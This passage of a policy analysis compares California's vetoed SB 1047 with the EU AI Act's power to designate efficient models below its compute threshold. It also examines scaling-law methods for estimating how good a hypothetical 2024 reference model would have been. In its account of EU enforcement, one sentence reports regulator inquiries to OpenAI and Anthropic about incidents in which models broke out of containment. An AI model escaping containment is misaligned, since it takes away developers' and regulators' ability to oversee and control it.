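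The greater obstacle was the $100 million cost floor, which only the Legislature could change. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations in 2027, for the reason the Assembly committee's staff had given, a model trained with that much compute would still have been exempt, because it cost only about $7 million to train at the 2024 price. Lowering the threshold below about 1.4 × 10^26 would have had no effect, and that limit would have risen as prices fell. In practice the agency could have made the law narrower but not broader. The committee's staff noted that the Legislature might have to act if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, the price was already below that.

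One provision of the final bill did extend to small models. It protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "including a model that is not a covered model". But it applied only to companies that also had a covered model, and to their contractors, so it did not protect employees of a startup that trained only cheap, efficient models.

### Newsom's veto

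The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) highlighted his concerns about which models the bill covered. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring how people use a model, such as whether they rely on it in high-risk settings or for important decisions, and for imposing strict standards on large models even when they perform basic functions.

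Wiener had spent the summer assuring critics that the bill would not regulate smaller models, and the governor now gave that as a reason to reject it. The deleted clause would have answered only part of this objection, so keeping it might not have saved the bill.

The clause suits small general-purpose models that are as capable as large ones, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Training V4-Pro took roughly 10^25 operations, so the final bill would have exempted it on both compute and cost. The spring text would very probably have covered it, because it performs about as well as a leading model released in 2025, after the clause's reference year.

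The clause would have made less difference in the months after the veto. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, outperformed Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta had trained Llama with less than half of 10^26 operations. A good 2024 model trained with the full 10^26 would probably have beaten both, so DeepSeek-V3 would probably have stayed outside the law even with the clause. The safeguard Newsom found missing in 2024 would therefore have mattered mostly in later years.

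No version of the clause would have covered specialized models like the narrow biology model described above, because every version used benchmarks for general-purpose systems. The February paragraph on single benchmarks would not have covered them either, because it applied to generally capable models with one weakness, and specialized models are weak at almost everything except one task.

The clause would also have missed a small model that is less capable overall than a large one but more dangerous. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition raised this case before the bill's first committee hearing, writing that "smaller and/or less performant models can present much greater risks". The bill already contained the equivalence clause, but the coalition still called the definition both too broad and too narrow. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would have answered this objection better. Neither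 compute nor benchmark performance measures how people use a model, so Newsom's complaint on this point would have applied equally to the spring text.

Restoring the clause would also have revived the fears about startups that led Wiener to add the cost floor. Newsom shared some of those fears. Around the time of the June amendments, he told reporters that he worried about over-regulation, though he also took AI developers' warnings seriously. Nothing in his veto message suggests that he would have signed a bill with broader coverage and the same duties. After the veto, he convened a working group to design a different framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

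## The EU AI Act's power to designate models below its compute threshold

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, eight weeks after Wiener removed the equivalence clause from SB 1047. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a power with much the same purpose as that clause. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if the model is as capable as the leading ones or has as much impact. Its developer then has the same duties as developers of models above the threshold. The power has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's published accounts of its enforcement record no use of it.

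A designated model joins the Act's class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Every provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. That provider loses the exemptions that the Act gives to open-source models. An efficient model outside the class is still regulated, but the Act does not require anyone to assess whether it is dangerous.

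### How Article 51 classifies models

Article 51 has three paragraphs, which the European Commission publishes in a consolidated text current to July 27, 2026.

A model can enter the class in two ways under paragraph 1. Point (a) covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Point (b) covers a model that the Commission decides has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a), taking into account criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after a panel of scientific experts alerts it.

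Under paragraph 2, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that it does. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and a model below the threshold may still have high-impact capabilities.

Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts are rules the Commission makes under authority from the Act, and here they can change the thresholds or add benchmarks and indicators. The paragraph gives better algorithms as one reason for such changes.

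Read literally, point (a) is an equivalence clause that applies automatically. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models would belong to the class, and its provider would have two weeks to notify the Commission under Article 52. The Commission doesn't apply it that way. According to a footnote in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), until a delegated act adds other triggers, providers must notify only if they cross 10^25 FLOP or heavily modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Heavy modification generally means using more than a third of the original training compute. In its answers, the Commission also says that providers below 10^25 FLOP are not expected to notify or to follow the safety and security rules unless it designates their model.

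Point (b) is therefore the only practical way to cover an efficient model. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could read point (a) more literally. Until then, a provider that relied on the Commission's advice would have a strong defense against a fine.

### What counts toward 10^25

The need for designation also depends on how the EU counts compute. According to *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, the count includes the main training run, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by other models).

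This probably puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro above the threshold, since its main run alone came within about 3% of it. V4.1-Flash would cross it only if the additional training and data more than doubled the compute of its main run.

If a provider trains a model on private data generated by a larger one, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the larger model. This favors distillation from an unreleased teacher, the arrangement that Pistillo and Villalobos described, but only if the Commission treats the student as a separate model. It might not, because its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and they mention distillation as one of the techniques that make the boundary between models hard to draw.

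### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex XIII*. Three describe what went into the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission can also gauge compute from estimates of the cost, duration or energy consumption of training.

Two more criteria concern what the model can do. One is the kinds of input and output it handles, including unusual ones such as biological sequences. The other is its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use.

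For the last two criteria, which measure reach, the Commission considers the number of registered end users and whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Annex presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

The criteria about inputs are an odd fit for a power meant to cover efficient models, because such models will score low on most of them. V4.1-Flash, for example, scores high only on the amount of training data, so the case for designating it would have to rest mainly on its performance. The Annex allows this, since it only requires the European Commission to take the criteria into account and gives them no weights. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", so a model with ordinary exam results could qualify because it works unsupervised for long periods.

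The EU's power is broader than a performance-equivalence clause because the Commission can also consider a model's reach. A cheap, moderately capable model that thousands of European companies had built into their products could have an equivalent impact without equivalent capabilities. The 10,000-user presumption settles only one criterion, though, and the Commission would still have to make an overall judgment. The number of registered users is also a poor measure of reach for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because people who run it on their own computers don't register with the provider.

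The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Under the guidelines' rough test, a model is general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 FLOP in training and can produce language, or turn text into images or video, though a model can pass the test without being general-purpose or fail it and still be so. The narrow biology model described earlier used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but it can't produce language and does only one thing, so the Commission could not designate it however dangerous it was. The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models that also handle such data. Newsom's complaint about small, specialized models would therefore apply to the AI Act as well.

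### The procedure on either side of the threshold

Under Article 52, the provider of a model that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate compute in advance, so a provider may learn this before training starts.

Under the guidelines, a provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It can use benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced models. It can't use its safeguards as an argument, because it still has to manage a risk that it has reduced. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and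 give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but it can still designate the model later.

Below 10^25, nothing happens until the Commission acts. It has to gather the evidence, apply the criteria and reach a decision, and the provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of that decision. (A second kind of designation deals with providers who should have notified and didn't. Their duties date back to the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine them. As the Commission reads the Act, this mostly concerns large models that someone has concealed.)

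SB 1047's clause would have required precautions during the training run, whereas the European Commission will usually designate a model after it is already on the market. This timing matters most for open models. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a 2025 set of questions and answers, warns that some safety measures are harder to implement after an open-source release, so providers may need to assess the risks beforehand. If the Commission designates an open model after its release, it is too late for the provider to do that, and nobody can recall parameters that other people have downloaded.

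The scientific panel is supposed to help the Commission notice such models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of all the panel's members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. After informing a board of member states' representatives, the Commission can then demand information from the provider and test the model.

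Article 52 has a drafting flaw. It allows designation after an alert about a concrete risk but doesn't mention alerts about Article 51, even though those concern classification. The practical effect is small because the Commission can also designate on its own initiative, so it could investigate after an Article 51 alert and use what it found.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk, including those above the threshold as well as designated ones, and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

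### Two standards of equivalence

The Act describes in two ways which models a designated model must be equivalent to. Article 3(64), as quoted in the guidelines, defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 51 refers back to this definition, so the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time. Recital 111 repeats the definition but describes designation in terms of capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold", which makes the comparison with models above 10^25 FLOP, and these need not be the most advanced.

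According to the Commission's questions and answers, the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. In early 2024, few other models had used that much compute, so the difference hardly mattered when the Act was drafted. Since then, the most advanced models and the models above the threshold have come to overlap less.

Suppose a company finishes a model in December 2026 that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. On an agreed index of general performance, the new model scores 70, the best models score 90, and typical models from 2024 that used just over 10^25 FLOP score 55. The new model easily meets the recital's standard, since the threshold captures much weaker models, but it fails the article's standard because it is 20 points behind the best models. If it also has few users, the Commission can designate it only under the recital's standard.

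The Act would presume that a rival's model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, even if it scored only 60, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. The provider could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that the same leading models score 90. If it failed or didn't try, it would have duties that the provider of the stronger model did not.

Conversely, a model can hardly match the leading models without also matching one above the threshold, as long as some of the leaders were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The article's standard is therefore the stricter of the two.

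DeepSeek-V3 shows how one model can pass both tests and later fail one of them. Because it beat Llama 3.1 405B, a model well above the EU threshold, it had a good case under the recital's standard from the start. In December 2024 it also had a fair case under the article's standard, since DeepSeek reported results about level with the leading closed models. Two years later it is plainly not among the most advanced models, although nothing about it has changed. (A designation would have little immediate effect in any case. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

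The threshold covers models of any quality, so a badly trained one could lower the recital's standard to almost nothing. The recital also sets no date for the comparison. The most sensible reading is probably that it refers to what models trained with 10^25 FLOP could typically do when the Act was passed. That would make it very similar to SB 1047's clause, but with a threshold ten times lower.

The standard in Article 3(64) probably prevails over the recital's, because recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles. The Commission reads the Act the same way. Its guidelines state that the level of capability that counts as high-impact is not fixed and should change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. Its FAQ describes designation as covering models equivalent to "the most advanced models".

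One argument for the moving standard is that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models, as the Commission mentions in its questions and answers. An ability that was alarming when it was new may be manageable once defenders have had time to prepare. That is plausible for persuasion or ordinary hacking, but much less so for biological weapons, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer because a better model exists.

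The choice of standard also affects how long a designation would last. Under the article's standard, a provider could ask for reassessment after six months and cite newer, better models as its new reasons. CAISI found V4-Pro about level with a model eight months older, so a model that just qualified could fall behind before its provider could ask. Under the recital's standard, newer models would not affect the designation.

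### The record up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to designate models for sixteen months, since the chapter of the Act containing Articles 51 and 52 took effect on August 2, 2025. The duties for providers took effect the same day, but the Commission's powers to demand documents, require access to models and impose fines came a year later. During that first year it relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" even after August 2026, with formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

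The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel in June 2026, for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). On July 20 it adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules for testing models and imposing fines but does not cover designation. Under these rules, the Commission can demand access to a model's parameters, its source code and everything that the provider's own employees can see. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the tests.

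Enforcement began on August 2. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission announced channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. It also reported that the scientific panel had recently met for the first time and that the AI Office had a new lead scientific adviser.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The date they went out, August 24, comes not from the Commission but from Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

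The latest account, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 25), reports that the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke out of containment. At its November 23 meeting in Brussels, the panel heard about the first enforcement actions and discussed the scope of its initial work.

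None of these documents mentions a designation, an alert from the panel or a published list of models with systemic risk. A secret designation seems unlikely, because the Commission has announced much smaller steps, including the appointment of a single adviser. It is still possible, since a designation takes effect when the provider hears of it and parts of the list may be confidential.

The missing list is more awkward than the lack of designations, because the Commission can choose whether to designate a model but Article 52 requires it to publish the list. Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP have had to notify the Commission since August 2025.

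There is also no sign of a delegated act on the thresholds or benchmarks. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still gives 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission has not announced a change since then. The conditions under which the guidelines expect only compute to trigger notification therefore still seem to hold.

### Why the power has gone unused

The Commission's accounts give no reason for the lack of designations, so every explanation is partly guesswork, though some of the conditions that might explain it are well documented.

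The institutions enforcing the Act were short of resources as well as late. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small office has to set priorities, and Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the office was expected to start with safety and security problems common to all providers, which would leave an unusual model from one company for later.

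This explains a slow start, but the Commission was still able to act. It could always designate a model without an alert from the panel, and it could test DeepSeek-V3 without formal powers because anyone can download the model.

**There is no agreed test for high-impact capabilities.** The guidelines state that the Commission still has to specify the tools for evaluating them. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released six external studies in October 2025 to help with this. One proposes a method for identifying high-impact capabilities with benchmarks. Another, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), examines reach. A year later, the panel was still discussing the scope of several subjects, including evaluations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’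 Safety Claims*, complained that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means.

There is documentation that no official test exists, but none showing what effect this has. Annex XIII lets the Commission weigh ordinary benchmarks and other evidence without an official method. A designation made that way would be lawful in principle, but easier to challenge in court than one based on an official method.

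**The burden of individual decisions.** No Commission document gives this burden as a reason, but it follows from the structure of the Act. The Commission has to make the case for designating a model below the threshold, whereas a provider above it has to disprove a presumption. Under the guidelines, providers get a hearing and access to the file before the Commission rejects their rebuttals, and a provider facing designation could presumably insist on the same. A designation might also be short-lived. It would carry over to later versions from the same pre-training run, but a new run would need a new decision, and DeepSeek replaced its V4 models within months.

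**Political pressure to simplify** the AI Act is the weakest of the explanations, since nothing in the documents cited here connects it to designation. In its explanatory memorandum for the amendments to the Act, the European Commission cited its commitment to lighten regulatory burdens, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) followed in July. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. The Lawfare article pointed out that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. By October the Commission was facing criticism from the other side, over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

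The compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is low enough that most leading models already exceed it and need no designation. Epoch AI's projections put many of them far above it. This would explain why the Commission has not used its power to designate models below the threshold. The explanation is an inference, but a convincing one, because it does not assume that anyone failed to do their job.

That leaves a small group of efficient models like V4.1-Flash, which are hard to designate under the Commission's own reading of the Act. The evidence above suggests that V4.1-Flash performs roughly like a leading model from 2025. By December 2026, that is probably too far behind the leaders to count as matching the most advanced models. The recital's standard would easily cover V4.1-Flash, but under the article's standard the Commission would have to wait for a model below 10^25 FLOP that rivals the best,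 or base its decision on impact, which would require evidence of how widely people use the model.

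## Comparing a model with one that was never trained

SB 1047's equivalence clause compared new models with a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. As far as is publicly known, no such model existed when the Senate passed the bill in May 2024. The bill's supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that such models "would be substantially more powerful than any model that exists today". xAI's Grok 3, the first model above that threshold in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), came out in February 2025, after the reference year.

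Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out the same month. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whose post appears on Simon Willison's blog, that its model would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch AI first put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP by working backward from its benchmark scores, but later guessed that it had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, at about $500 million, which implies well over 10^26. Estimating from scores gives too low a figure for a model that performs poorly for its size, as GPT-4.5 may have done. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

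### What the clause doesn't specify

A compute budget and a year don't determine how good a model is. Two teams with 10^26 operations each in 2024 would have made different choices, and a court applying the clause would have had to decide whose choices to assume.

**Algorithms and data.** Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some developers have better algorithms and data than others at any given time, and argues that better data may explain most of the recent gains in efficiency. Companies keep much of their work on algorithms and data secret. The clause's description would fit both a model trained on raw web text and one trained on carefully filtered and synthetic data.

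**Size and amount of data.** By the rule of six, 10^26 operations are enough to train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. That is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that gives the best performance for a fixed budget. The same budget could instead train a model with 300 billion parameters on 56 trillion tokens. Many developers would prefer the smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

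**Post-training**, the work done after the main training run, makes a bigger difference. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Around September 2024, developers learned to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques reduce the main-run compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about ten. They arrived partway through the clause's reference year, so a model trained with December 2024 methods could have them, while one trained with January methods would not.

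**Test conditions.** Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores often depend heavily on the prompt's wording, the software around the model and the computation allowed for each answer. The clause didn't specify whether the reference model could search the web or try a problem several times.

It also didn't specify whether the reference developer was typical or excellent. A higher standard for the reference model means the clause covers fewer new models, because fewer can match it. A developer who wanted to avoid coverage would therefore argue for a higher standard than a regulator would.

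### The argument that compute is enough

A defender of the clause can answer that these details matter less than they seem to, because compute largely determines performance. The argument extends the scaling laws behind compute thresholds:

1. A model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors, falls predictably as training compute rises.
2. Lower loss brings higher benchmark scores.
3. An expert can therefore estimate what the hypothetical model would have scored, and compare a real model with that estimate.

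The usual formula for loss has one term for model size and one for data:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to small training runs. If a developer splits its compute optimally between model size and data, the avoidable loss (the loss above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). If α and β were both 0.3, for example, ten times more compute would cut the avoidable loss by 29%.

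Recent tests of this relationship are encouraging. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to training runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained five larger models to test it, the largest with 113 times as much compute. Every prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss. The models were trained on particle-physics data, so the result applies to language models only by analogy. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that carefully tuned models with only a few million parameters also follow scaling laws, but it warns that extrapolating from them requires care. It also cites a survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce.

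The clause requires only a short extrapolation. 10^26 FLOP is only 2.6 times the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Meta's researchers could probably have predicted the loss of a version trained with that much compute very accurately.

But that would be a prediction about Meta's model, and another developer's curve can have different constants or even a different slope. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern Transformer, the standard design for language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Developers also measure loss on different texts, so the figures they report can't be compared directly.

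### From loss to benchmark scores

The law would have used benchmarks, whose scores change less regularly than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or followed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a predictable trend in one research group's experiments but not in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices.

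Many of the models in these experiments were small, and some tasks may have looked erratic because none of the models could do them. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task scores as an open challenge, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of extrapolation methods, uses only loss in order to avoid "the unpredictable dynamics of downstream tasks".

The best evidence on the other side comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skipped loss and predicted the score directly from compute:

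−log(score) = A / C^α

Here C is training compute, the score is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the two constants differ for each benchmark. The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict scores for models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points on twelve benchmarks, although it was 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A version that allowed for different balances of model size and data was about as accurate, so the choice of balance seems to be a manageable source of uncertainty.

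A range of 6.7 is more than enough to get from Llama 3.1 405B to 10^26. The largest models in the experiment used about 2,500 times less compute than the threshold, but OpenAI has reported a similar success at a larger scale. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousand times less compute.

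An average over many tests is also easier to predict than a single test, which helps a clause about general performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation in models' scores, and that only the largest factor rose clearly with compute. A measure built around that factor should therefore track compute better than most individual benchmarks.

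So a developer can often predict the scores of its own larger models reasonably well. The predictions by Krajewski and his colleagues depended on using the same architecture and training method throughout and, for the direct formula, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. An expert estimating the scores of the clause's reference model would have no such fixed method.

### Different developers, equal compute

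Public data can't supply the missing information. Epoch AI points out that data on existing models don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times more compute and the techniques of the time. Applying SB 1047's clause requires almost exactly that kind of estimate.

The data do give an idea of how much developers differ in compute efficiency. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. After the researchers adjusted for release date, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient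 than those at the 10th.

The same researchers found that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. That figure comes from decomposing the scores of the best models of different periods, whose compute rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, so a fivefold difference in skill hardly matters by comparison. A defender of the clause could reasonably cite the figure, but when a court has to compare several possible models that all used 10^26 operations, any differences between them must come from something other than compute.

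Zhang and colleagues probably come closest to a method for calculating a reference score. Using thousands of models, they estimated the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. On four of six benchmarks, when they fitted a curve to models from one period, the share of models from the next period that scored above it was within two percentage points of the intended 2%.

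A legislature could adopt this method, but that would make best practice the standard, so the clause would cover fewer models. The legislature would also need to specify a more precise date than a year. In mathematics, the curve fitted to models released by June 2024 was already too low for those released between July and September.

### What a factor of five does to a borderline case

Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out about a month apart in 2025. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 achieved similar performance with around a fifth of the training compute. It estimates that Grok 4 used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put GPT-5 near 10^26, but cautions that the gap may not reflect genuine progress in software.

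Suppose that developers in 2024 also differed by a factor of five, with the average developer in the middle on a multiplicative scale. The most efficient developer then gets √5, or about 2.2, times as much from its compute as the average one, and the least efficient gets 2.2 times less. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP could perform like an average developer's model trained with anything from

10^26 ÷ √5 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^26 × √5 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

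We can turn this range into scores using the estimates by Mertens and colleagues. In their data, 2.2 times as much compute multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 1.3. If an average developer's 10^26 model would score 60 on a benchmark, the least efficient developer's would score 53 and the most efficient developer's 66. Suppose a startup trains a model below the threshold and it scores 58.

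| Who trained the reference model | Average developer's compute for the same performance | Reference score | Is the startup's model covered at 58? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least efficient developer | 4.5 × 10^25 | 53 | yes |
| Average developer | 10^26 | 60 | only if two points short counts as "similar" |
| Most efficient developer | 2.2 × 10^26 | 66 | probably not |

All three readings fit the words of the clause, and more testing of the startup's model would not help to choose between them.

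A factor of five may also be too small. Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Grok 4 scores 2.51. If scores rise with compute as they do within Meta's Llama families, that lead corresponds to about 2.3 times as much compute. At equal performance, the gap between the two developers would then be more than elevenfold, and the range for the reference model would run from about 3 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^26. This estimate is rough because the Llama models don't use reasoning techniques, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 do.

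On other tests, Grok 4 scored higher than GPT-5. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that Grok 4 scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while GPT-5 scored 9.9%. They were almost level on the easier ARC-AGI-1, at about 68% and 65.7%. So even for two real models, whether they performed similarly depends on the test.

### When a rough judgment is enough

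The phrase "could reasonably be expected" does not require an exact score, and courts routinely apply reasonableness standards without formulas. This defense works well when a model's performance is far from the cutoff.

The scale by Ho and colleagues can be used to estimate how high a model must score to match the reference model. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on it, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97. Epoch AI estimates that each took a little under 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Increasing their compute to 10^26 would add about 0.17 to each score, so the reference model would score between 1.9 and 2.1. If it also had reasoning training, which is worth about ten times more compute, it would score between 2.3 and 2.5.

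| Model | Capability score | Matches a reference without reasoning (1.9–2.1)? | Matches a reference with reasoning (2.3–2.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | no | no |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | yes | no |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | yes | yes |

The usual error in these compute figures, a factor of 2.2, would move the reference by about 0.13 in either direction. That shift is too small for GPT-4 to match the reference. The reference could reach GPT-5's level only if it had reasoning training and the error also moved it up.

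DeepSeek's V4-Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, so it is an easy case even if no expert could say exactly what the reference model would score.

The hard case is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Epoch AI thinks it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It matches a 10^26 FLOP model that has had no reasoning training but falls short of one that has. Two reasonable experts could agree on everything about o1-mini and still disagree about whether the clause covers it, because they compared it with different models. A standard of reasonable expectation allows for uncertainty about how well a model will perform, but it doesn't specify which version of the reference model a court should use.

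### Later models as evidence

Comparisons with models that have crossed the threshold since 2024 can help, mainly by showing that a smaller model is covered. Grok 4 was trained with 2025 methods and about five times the threshold compute, so a smaller model that matches it almost certainly also matches a 10^26 model from 2024. Falling short of Grok 4 is little evidence that a model isn't covered, because the 2024 reference model would probably have fallen short too.

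Grok 3 is closer in time, and xAI probably did much of the work in 2024, since training runs of that size take months. It could count as a real example of the reference model. However, Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the clause's minimum. It may also have been inefficient. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* describes Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B as models widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms.

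These two differences from an average 10^26 model have opposite effects. If xAI was 4.6 times less efficient than the average developer, Grok 3 would perform the same as an average 10^26 model. If xAI was only 2.2 times less efficient, Grok 3 would perform like an average model trained with about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and a standard based on it would be too high. Nobody outside xAI knows which figure is closer to the truth.

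Older models can provide a lower limit. A new model that merely matches Llama 3.1 405B probably doesn't match what a competent developer could have trained in 2024 with 2.6 times as much compute. Comparisons with real models on either side of the threshold can thus settle many cases, but for models in between, the outcome depends on the details of the hypothetical model.

Evidence from later models also comes too late for some developers. A company that finished training a model in late 2024 had no public model above 10^26 to compare it with. Grok 3's later release could help a court estimate how good the reference model would have been, but it couldn't change what the company had reason to expect when it began training.

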